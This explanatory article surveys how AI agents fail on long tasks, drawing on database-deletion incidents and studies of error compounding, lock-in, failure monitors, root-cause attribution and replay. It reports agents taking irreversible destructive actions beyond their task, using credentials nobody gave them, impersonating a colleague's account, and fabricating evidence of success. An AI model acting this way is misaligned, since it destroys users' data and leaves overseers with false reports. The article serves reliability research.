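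On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and reported it on September 10, 84 days after the incident. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed breaches that its models had carried out during misconfigured evaluations (tests of what a model can do). The earliest dated back to April, so Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to disclose it, at least three months.

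In the sum of expected harm, those 44 days all count towards D, the time it takes to notice and trace a failure, whereas Crane knew about his deletion within ten minutes. Both companies probably also watch their own agents more closely than an ordinary customer would, so the same kind of access by a customer's agent might well go unnoticed for longer.

Backups do not help with exposed private files either, because a provider can restore a deleted database but cannot take back what a person or system has already read. At best it can find out which files the agent opened and where their contents went, remove any copies, and warn the people affected. All of this gets harder as logs expire and copies spread.

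### Who was to blame for PocketOS?

Four companies were involved in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the editor that ran it, Railway hosted the data and PocketOS stored the token. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop an agent from altering or destroying live systems, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but neither stopped the deletion. Crane also points to an earlier failure, in December 2025, when a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to restrict the agent to planning.

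He considers Railway's failings arguably worse because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. Its API allowed deletions without confirmation, its ordinary backups were stored on the same volume as the original data, and its tokens granted too many permissions. He says less about the model, leaving its share of the responsibility for a separate article. He does stress that he was already paying for the most capable model available, which answers the objection that he should have bought a better one.

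Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed any action had called an old part of the API. Abdelwahab similarly says that the request had a valid token and that the API executed it as it would have for any automated script. He adds that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift until deletion seems like a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

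Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit its tokens, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, as well as the account-wide kind that PocketOS had. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the difference obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required. The limits he describes mostly restrict where a token works, whereas Crane wanted limits on what it can do, so that a token made for web domains could never delete a volume.

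Some users blamed Crane himself. One wrote on Railway's forum that customers would be fine as long as they did not leave a powerful token in a random file. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. That is a fair defence of storing it, but it doesn't explain why PocketOS's only other copy of its data was three months old. The developer who lost 48,218 files was criticised more harshly for also lacking a recent backup, and largely accepted the criticism.

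For correction, it matters more which party could have prevented the accident than who deserves most of the blame. Here, each party could have prevented it: the agent by asking before deleting, the editor by enforcing its own guardrails, and Railway by limiting the token to web domains or delaying the deletion by 48 hours. The delay was the easiest to introduce, and it protects customers whatever agent they use, even when they make the mistake themselves. But it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. An agent that looks for a credential nobody gave it can do the same with another provider, and that part of the failure lies in the model and the harness.

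Replit's problem was simpler because it supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, so Masad could accept responsibility and change all three. PocketOS depended on several companies, each of which could truthfully point to faults in another's product.

### How far to trust these accounts

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the people who were harmed, often writing in anger within a day or two. Crane appears to contradict himself at least once in his post, quoting a reply from Cooper and then complaining that Cooper has not responded publicly. Railway also has an interest in its account, since Abdelwahab's article recommends the company's own agent and tools. The details that both sides confirm deserve the most weight, and for PocketOS these include the command, the account-wide token and the recovery.

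No second party has confirmed the case of the 48,218 files, and the original post is gone. The figures are consistent with one another and the mechanism is technically plausible, but other stories of this kind have turned out to be wrong. Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, debated a report that Claude Code kept destroying a user's unsaved work. The user then found that the cause was one of their own tools, which was running on the same computer and resetting the folder at regular intervals.

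In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports that they asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder and it began deleting files across the whole drive. The user noticed only when error messages appeared, and puts the loss at 700 gigabytes. Others in the thread independently describe similar failures, which makes a shared fault more likely, but no outside party has verified the reports.

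None of these sources counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate the probability p in the sum of expected harm. Ten failures in ten thousand runs would imply a much higher p than ten in ten billion. The cases are also a biased sample of the damage. People post about a database deleted in nine seconds, but a customer whose agent corrupted a few records last month may not have noticed yet.

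## How early does a run go wrong, and how late does it show?

The deletions that make the news take seconds, but the mistake behind one can happen much earlier. The shop's agent matched a name to the wrong database forty steps before it deleted anything. Several teams have read large collections of agents' runs step by step and found that the error that makes a run fail usually comes early, while the first sign of trouble comes late or never.

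### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task takes T steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, and any error ruins the run. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

q^T.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and the chance that it has made no errors drops below half at step 69. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

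*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to data from the research organisation METR, which measures a task by how long it takes a person. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, this was 59 minutes. A constant failure rate then implies 80% success on tasks of about 19 minutes, which is close to the 15 minutes METR measured, given the noise. It also implies 99% success only on tasks of under a minute.

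Ord did not run a formal statistical test, and he called the evidence suggestive. He also noticed that people do better than the formula predicts. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at 1.5 hours, and more than 20% did at 12 hours. Ord puts the formula's prediction for 12 hours at about 6%, though halving every 1.5 hours would give less than 1%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the sample may mix people of different ability.

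The formula misleads in two ways. First, an error need not ruin the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small model, using invented numbers, in which a run is clean, contaminated or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive, although the agent makes new errors at the same rate.

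One error also raises the chance of the next. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, human-checked labels mark each step as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

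At the software engineering rates, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors occurred independently, a quarter of runs of the average length, 28 steps, would have no errors. Because errors cluster, about 43% would have none. A developer who puts the average error rate into the formula will therefore underestimate both how many runs stay error-free and how badly the others go after the first error.

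Errors can cluster without causing one another, because a hard task produces more errors at every step. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite better evidence of causation from an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps. Later accuracy fell, so earlier errors cause at least some of the later ones.

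The formula's predictions for longer tasks have been too high in some tests and too low in others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model achieved 22.2%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts about 34%. That average then stayed level on the longest tasks.

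### Three points in a failed run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how single runs fail. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands and passes only if the final state of the machine satisfies the tests. They ran seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses, and reused public runs of the same combinations where they could. After dropping incomplete runs, and tasks that some combinations had not finished, they had 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs had failed.

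They marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the step that determines the failure, and it may not be the first error. Lock-in is the point after which no recovery is observed. The third point is the first visible sign of the error, such as a failed command. The observability lag is the number of steps between lock-in and that sign.

The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in around step 12 and the first visible sign around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so failure was typically locked in before the halfway point. The figure for the first sign covers only the runs in which one appeared, and 28% of failed runs received no error signal.

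The median window for saving a run, between the error and lock-in, was one step, even though the median error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. The difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. Suppose one run goes wrong at step 2 and locks in at step 14, a second goes wrong at 7 and locks in at 8, and a third goes wrong at 11 and locks in at 12. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 12, 1 and 1 steps, so the median window is one step.

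The windows in the real data varied just as widely. In 39% of failed runs, the error and the lock-in happened at the same step. In 44%, the window was at least three steps, and in 239 runs, a fifth of the total, it was longer than ten. The shop's agent would be in this last group, since nothing was lost until the deletion.

Lock-in describes what agents did, and Zhao and colleagues stress that it does not show recovery was impossible. A better agent or a person stepping in might have saved some of these runs later. Two people marked each failed run and agreed closely on the three points, but both started from a draft written by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more alike. People who label runs without a shared draft often disagree about which step is to blame.

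### A directory change that failed silently

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a project folder that Git tracks. At step 2 the agent searched for the repository and ran a command to move into it. The move failed, but the terminal printed nothing, just as it does when a move succeeds. So the agent made the decisive error of carrying on as if it were in the repository.

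At step 6 the agent tried to set up a Git branch, again got no output, and began to build the site in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues date lock-in to this step because the agent never went back to check which folder it was in. It then wrote every page of the site without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to record its work, and Git returned the error "not a git repository". That message came 17 steps after lock-in and 21 after the original mistake.

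As with the shop's agent, each later command made sense given the first mistake. Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have exposed that mistake at once.

### Why the errors happened

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 57.9% of failed runs the error was what they call epistemic, meaning that the agent had the information it needed, or could easily have got it, but did not use it properly. The most common epistemic error was a false premise, in which the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. This accounted for 30.7% of all failures. In another 14.9% the agent ignored or lost track of a stated requirement. Lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8% of failures, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the remaining 9.4%.

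In one false-premise case, Gemini had to create a shared folder in a system directory. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error that `sudo` was not installed. Gemini misread this as a lack of permission. It created the folder somewhere else, set the access rules there, then checked the rules on that misplaced folder and found them correct.

Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures. That consistency gives some reason to expect the same pattern in newer models. The result also means that more knowledge would not have prevented most of these failures, although checking assumptions might have.

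Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different kind of work, examining 95 failed runs by teams of agents that were mostly answering research questions. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling and no person has checked a sample, so the exact percentages are less reliable than those of Zhao and colleagues.

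### Recovery, and what agents do without it

Successful runs often contain errors. Of the 610 successful runs in the Terminal-Bench collection, 71% recovered from at least one error. When the failed runs are included, this implies that roughly 27% of all runs with an error still succeeded. Rahman and colleagues report a similar figure, 30.5%, but the two results are not independent because both teams took many of their runs from the same public collection.

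Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But before lock-in, the agent reacted to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should stop and question its diagnosis once a repair takes far more steps than usual.

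In 82% of failed runs, the agent kept working after lock-in, and in most of the wasted steps it repaired the wrong thing or repeated what had already failed.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
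| Claiming success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The table understates fabricated success because it often accompanied another activity. Counting every case, agents made up results or evidence of completion in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause. Developers who rely on an agent's reports to learn of failures therefore get the least reliable reports from the runs that most need attention.

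Whether an agent recovers also depends on the feedback it gets from its environment. In runs studied by Rahman and colleagues, software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time yet solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message prompted them to fix it. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues call this contrast directional because it rests on smaller samples. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, reports that accuracy per step never recovered after an error.

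They also found that about 43% of their failed runs had no single turning point, and the failure built up through several weak decisions. Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failed run, so some of their step numbers may assign a gradual failure to a single step.

### Watching a run in progress

All these labels come from people who knew how the run ended. To see whether anyone could have caught the failures in time, Zhao and colleagues built a monitor by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asking whether the run had already locked in. They tested it on 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

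When the monitor flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time (precision). But it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements (recall). Its median lead time was zero. It flagged 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

The requirements helped because many errors are invisible without them. When an agent struggled with a broken environment, the errors were visible, and the monitor caught 38% of those cases from behaviour alone. An agent that ignores a requirement can look normal, and the monitor caught 3% of those cases without the requirements and 22% with them. The shop's engineer has the same difficulty, because a log of an agent deleting an old test database looks normal to anyone who does not know which database is which.

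The precision would also be lower in ordinary use, where failures are rarer. Zhao and colleagues report false alarms on 2–3% of early openings from successful runs. If one run in a hundred has locked in and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it would raise about 29 correct alarms and 198 false ones in 10,000 runs.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested a similar monitor on agents searching the web. Halfway through a run, the monitor had a 68% chance of ranking a run that would fail as riskier than one that would succeed, where guessing gives 50%. The agent's stated confidence scored 56% on the same measure. At the end of the run, the agent's confidence scored 93% and the monitor scored 81%.

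Even 68% may overstate how well the monitor predicts failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an analysis which found that nearly all the comparisons behind such scores are between runs of different tasks, so a monitor can score well by recognising hard tasks. When the analysis compared runs of the same task, early predictions were barely better than chance.

### Harm in runs that pass

The timestamps come from runs that failed their tests, but a run can pass and still do damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, some of them in runs scored as solved. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation. The run passed its tests, so a developer who reviewed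 only failed runs would have missed it.

An agent can also do harm unrelated to the tested result. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never restored the account's name.

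With harm of this kind, a lag inside a run becomes the delay D in the sum of expected harm. Ten steps may take an agent only minutes, but if the run ends without a visible sign of failure, the delay lasts until somebody finds the damage. In 84.1% of the failed software engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the last step looked correct on its own.

### Newer models and longer work

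The models in *Failure as a Process* date from 2025 and had success rates of 19% to 45%, depending on the combination. Stronger models complete more of these tasks, so the step numbers may have changed. No comparable set of timestamps exists for the leading models of late 2026, but there is evidence on how their errors carry forward.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents built on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had to build a software feature and then extend it in the same workspace, over 2 to 10 stages. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agent never saw the results. The setup resembles working for a developer who keeps asking for additions without checking the earlier work.

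The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and ended with a working feature in 28.5%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, the rates were 83.6% and 49.3%. If the agents passed each stage independently at the first-stage rate, they would complete 39% of two-stage tasks and at most 10% of those with five or more. They actually completed 44.4% and 1.5%. Longer features may also be harder from the start, so compounding may not explain all of the shortfall on the longer tasks.

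Success at one stage strongly predicted success at the next. The agents produced the new behaviour correctly in 70.2% of stages that followed a pass and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. When Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%, so hard tasks do not explain the gap. Part of it may arise because weaker agents fail both stages, though the gap also appeared for every agent separately. Defects left over from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the later failures.

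In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When it did notice, it repaired the error in 34 of 50 cases. So these agents can often correct a mistake they know about, and their main weakness is finding it. A person checking between stages could catch the errors they miss. Wang, Wu and colleagues use a four-level delegation scale in which the user explains the fix, points to the fault, says only that a stage failed, or says nothing, but they tested only the last level.

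The agents' own tests were a poor substitute for the hidden tests. Of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Among those that came after a failed stage, 24.5% passed, partly because the agents seldom retested earlier work. When their own tests failed at the end of a stage, the agents blamed an unrelated or older problem in 321 of 367 cases. In only 23 of those 321 had they run the same test on the stage's starting code, which would have shown whether they were right.

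## Can the step that caused a failure be identified?

Developers who patch only the last step of a failed run can leave the original error in place. At the shop, a check on deletions would protect the next customer's orders, but the agent would still confuse databases with similar names, and on another task it might send test emails to real customers. If the developers trace the failure back to the step where the agent confused the two databases, they can make the harness label each database clearly, which deals with both problems.

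The damage is easier to find in a transcript than the mistake that caused it. A wrong assumption looks like any other line of the agent's reasoning, while the damage it leads to comes with an error message or a failed test. The same symptom can also have many causes. In a study of 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues found 44 in which an agent had checked faulty work and approved it. The fault began with a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in another 16, a garbled handoff between agents in 6, a misread result in 4 and defective instructions in 2. A developer who knew only that the check had missed a fault would not know what it should have looked for.

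### Reading the transcript for the cause

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure. They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and continuing correctly from there, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they treat the earliest as the cause. Suppose the shop's agent picks the wrong database at step 2 and deletes it at step 42. Correcting either step would save the orders, so step 2 is the cause.

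The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that answer questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault in each failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. The definition of the step at fault depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the labels are judgements the experts made from reading the logs.

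GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It named the exact step most often when it read one step at a time, but was right in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have scored about 12%, averaged the same way. On runs of more than 90 steps, every method scored close to zero.

The models were more useful for spotting patterns across many failures. In one hand-built team of agents, every method identified the agent responsible for the most failures, which may be all a developer needs to decide which agent to improve first.

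Finding the step that caused a failure in a long run is still difficult for more recent models. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which the step labelled as the cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and the paper's own method found it in 24.1%.

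### Why early errors are harder to find

Coding runs are especially hard to read because most of the text is tool output. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) presents a diagnosis tool that starts from the failed test and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. It hides the tool output of about 95% of the steps, but keeps any output that contains code changes or words such as "error" visible. A model then reads the shortened transcript and opens hidden output when it needs to.

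The tool was tested on 102 failed runs in which people had labelled the earliest decisive error. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified the exact step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods, and came within three steps in 65.7%.

But accuracy depended heavily on where the error fell. The tool was right 19–26% of the time for errors in the first fifth of a run, depending on the model behind it, and 54–57% of the time for errors near the middle. Of its wrong guesses, 81% placed the error too late, by an average of 14.5 steps.

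When an error occurs in the middle of a run, the tool can compare the sound work before it with the work after it. An early error leaves no visible turning point because nearly the whole run rests on it. The tool often chose the step where a flawed plan first appeared in the code. This difficulty matters because decisive errors in coding runs usually come early.

The test may also make the task look easier than it is. Wang, Xie and Huo started with 500 runs, removed those with unclear tasks or unfair tests, and kept only runs with exactly one failing test, so that each would have a single identifiable cause. They checked 30 labels by correcting the blamed step and letting the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. This is better evidence than agreement between readers. But they do not describe rerunning the same 30 with the original step left in place, so it is unclear how many would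 have succeeded anyway.

### Restarting the agent from each step

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent's chance of success changes over a run. It defines the prefix value at a step as the probability that the agent will complete the task if it continues from there with the steps it has left.

To estimate it, they take a failed run and rerun its recorded commands in order in a fresh copy of the environment. After each command, they check that the output and the changed files match the record. They save the machine's state every five steps at first, and every ten later.

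The agent then receives the record up to a saved point and continues from there, eight separate times. The estimated prefix value is the share of these attempts that pass the task's own tests.

If the value falls sharply between two saved points, they repeat this at steps in between until they narrow the drop to a single step, then raise the number of attempts on each side of it to 32. They also look for the point of no return, the earliest step from which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success stays below 15%.

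In an invented example, developers replay two eight-step versions of the shop's run in a sandbox with copies of both databases. The agent succeeds if it moves the test database and leaves the customers' orders intact. The developers let the agent continue 20 times from each point.

| Steps completed | What the agent has just done in run A | Chance of success, run A | Chance of success, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
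| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Listed the databases | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Read the configuration | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Took the live database for the test copy | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Planned the move | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Created the smaller database | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 6 | Wrote the script | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 7 | Deleted the "old" database | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 8 | Reported success | 0.00 | 0.00 |

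In run A, the chance of success falls from 0.55 to 0.10 at step 3, which is 75% of the total loss of 0.60. This makes the failure a cliff, which Shen and colleagues define as a failure where a single step accounts for at least half of the loss. A reader of the transcript would probably blame the deletion at step 7, but the chance of success was already zero by then. No successes in 20 attempts is enough to be 95% confident that the true chance is below 15%, so run A passes the point of no return at step 6.

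In run B, no step accounts for more than 0.15, a quarter of the loss. Shen and colleagues call this erosion. The largest drop is still at step 3, but fixing that step alone would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Where the chance of success fell

Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, eight times on each of 150 software tasks. They drew curves only for tasks that the agent passed between two and six times, which gave them 47 failed runs. Of these, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion, so in most of the failures no single step accounted for half of the loss.

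The biggest drop in success rate often came at a step that looked harmless. In a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned its attention to the wrong part of the code. When Shen and colleagues restarted it from just before the search, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, compared with none of 32 from just after.

They also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each failed run, using instructions that Rahman and colleagues had written. The models marked a step in 162 of 188 answers and found no mistake in the rest. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of the marked steps. Only 7 answers named the step with the largest drop.

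The models placed 67 of the 162 labels before the largest drop, often on something that looked like a mistake but did no harm, and 43 after the point of no return. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human software engineer marked at most one of those runs as faulty, but when Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the steps the engineer blamed, 5 showed no drop either.

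The curves are uncertain too. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, so some of the models' apparent misses may be measurement errors. The 66% figure is more reliable because they tested the blamed steps directly, but with as few as 16 attempts on each side of a step, they could easily have missed a small drop.

### What a restart gains

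If a run is likely to fail, the agent may do better to restart the task with the steps it has left. Shen and colleagues calculated the effect of restarting as soon as a fresh attempt's chance of success was at least 0.10 higher than that of continuing. For a random run on the affected tasks, this raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a model had blamed lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the models often blamed a step too late and because some would have interrupted runs that were going well.

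The calculation favours the curves because it assumes that their user never restarts a run that would have succeeded, but counts each successful run the models flag against them. Shen and colleagues did test part of the calculation by restarting the agent 240 times at the points they had measured. The agent succeeded in 39% of those attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

A developer could not use the method during a run, because each curve took an average of 331 continuations. The gain of 0.13 is better read as an estimate of how much knowing the right moment would help. A second, smaller model gained only 0.05, since a fresh start helps less when the agent usually fails anyway. In its 60 failed runs, there was no drop at 63% of the blamed steps, which confirmed the result on blame. Both models come from the same family and ran in the same harness, so other agents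 may behave differently.

### Mistakes the agent always makes

The prefix value compares each action with what the same agent usually does at that point. If the shop's agent picked the wrong database every time, its chance of success would be zero from the start and no step would show a drop. The prefix value can therefore miss mistakes that an agent makes every time, which are the ones a developer most needs to fix. Of the 150 tasks, 28 failed in all eight runs, and Shen and colleagues could not draw useful curves for them.

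*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied failures that a retry would seldom fix, using 62 failed runs by small models in a simulated back office of an online retailer. Each of 13 stronger models read each failed run in full, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue from there five times. They did the same with the original action and subtracted its success rate, to avoid crediting the replacement for successes that came from retrying alone.

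Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, and the smallest increase was 32.3 points. The differences between the models were too uncertain to rank them. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs.

The choice of step can matter a lot, as in one failed run where the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one in five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and all five attempts failed, although three in five had succeeded with the original refund.

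Again, agreeing with other readers about which step caused a failure did not mean finding a repair. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most of the other models, a higher rate than any other model, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

Canale and Soulis score whether an action rescues the run, but that action may come at a different step from the one where the run first went wrong. Rewriting one email rescues one run but doesn't fix the agent, so a developer still has to find out why it leaves things out of its emails.

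### Evidence that the agents did not use

The transcript contained the evidence that would have exposed the error in 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

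The evidence often points to an earlier step than the one a reader would blame for a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues took 88 runs from Who&When and compared the step where they thought the fault had entered with the step the original experts had labelled. They chose the same step in 40 runs and an earlier one in 37, usually because the agents' plan already contained the wrong assumption before they acted on it.

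In some runs, no agent was at fault for the final answer. A text search of the original logs found that 26 of the hand-built team's 58 runs crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these, the Who&When labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the one whose request was rejected. Improving the labeled agent might help with other tasks, but it would not stop the harness from producing such answers.

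Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan. No response fully removed the corrupted state (the false belief or bad data left by the error), and only four removed part of it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the last one, and soon got stuck in the same way.

Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own state to just before the error would have remedied the failure in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the agents had already corrupted their shared state.

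These figures are a language model's judgements, although the count of crashed runs does not depend on them, and Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun any of the agents. The figure of 35 may be too low, because in the restarts on the Matplotlib task the agent sometimes avoided its mistake on a second attempt without any correction. The runs also took place in sandboxes where no agent changed a shared or outside system. The study therefore gives no evidence on failures like the one at PocketOS, where the agent's own state was a minor part of the problem.

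### Rebuilding the moment before the error

To restart an agent from the middle of a run, developers must recreate its environment as it was at that step. Even in containers with no network connection, Shen and colleagues could exactly reproduce only 74% of the runs they tried. The others contained commands whose output changed each time.

A rebuilt state can also look right but be wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failures in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. With the original settings reconstructed as far as possible, 42 runs matched the recorded printed output, database changes and test result. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Much of the gap came from harmless differences in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login. When they ignored the text, 66 matched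 without the reset.

In one case, Liu and Lu rebuilt the same run in both ways, and both versions passed all three checks. They then ran the same extra program on each. The program could edit a playlist in the first version, but the app refused the edit in the second. The first version had issued a new token for nearly every login, while the second had reused a single token, so when the program logged out, it cancelled the token it needed for the edit. The original run had also reused a single token, so only the second version was faithful on this point. A developer who restarted an agent from the first version could see it make an edit that the app would have refused in the original run.

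Live systems are much harder to rebuild than these simulations. Customers keep placing orders while the shop's agent works, the cloud provider's servers change, and an email cannot be unsent. If the developers replayed the agent's commands on the real system, they could delete the database again. They would instead need copies of both databases from before the run, stand-ins for every outside service the agent used, and a complete record of the replies it received.

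When researchers can't run a repair to test it, they tend to predict whether it would have worked. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding and repairing agents' errors, runs its repairs when the task allows it. For web browsing, it has a language model read the altered transcript and estimate whether the repair would have succeeded.

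## Why do imitated agents drift, and when does correction by an expert help?

Once developers know where a run went wrong, they can show the agent what it should have done there. How much this helps depends partly on how the agent learned to act, and agents learn much of their behaviour by copying. Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that even the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word of existing text, is imitation. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs to imitate experts have worked out how copied behaviour goes wrong and when an expert's corrections can fix it.

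### Learning only from good driving

Suppose a company trains a self-driving car on recordings of a careful driver. The recordings pair each camera image with how far the driver turned the wheel at that moment, and the car's software learns to predict the steering from the image. This is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation, or state) to copy an expert's recorded actions. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly every image shows the road from there.

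The trained car copies the driver well, but at some point it steers slightly too far to the right. It now sees the road from an angle that is rare in the recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake. That mistake takes it to an even less familiar position, and eventually it hits the kerb. The mismatch between the states seen in training and the states the agent's own actions lead to is called covariate shift. A spam filter doesn't have this problem, because how it classifies one email doesn't affect which email arrives next.

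More recordings of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The kart fell off just as often when they added more laps by a human player, because the laps were very similar and did not teach the program how to recover from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained to copy an expert often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped in time and never had to get unstuck.

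The online shop's agent may have a similar problem, because records of competent engineers at work would seldom include one forty steps into a job on the wrong database.

### Why a small error rate can cost so much

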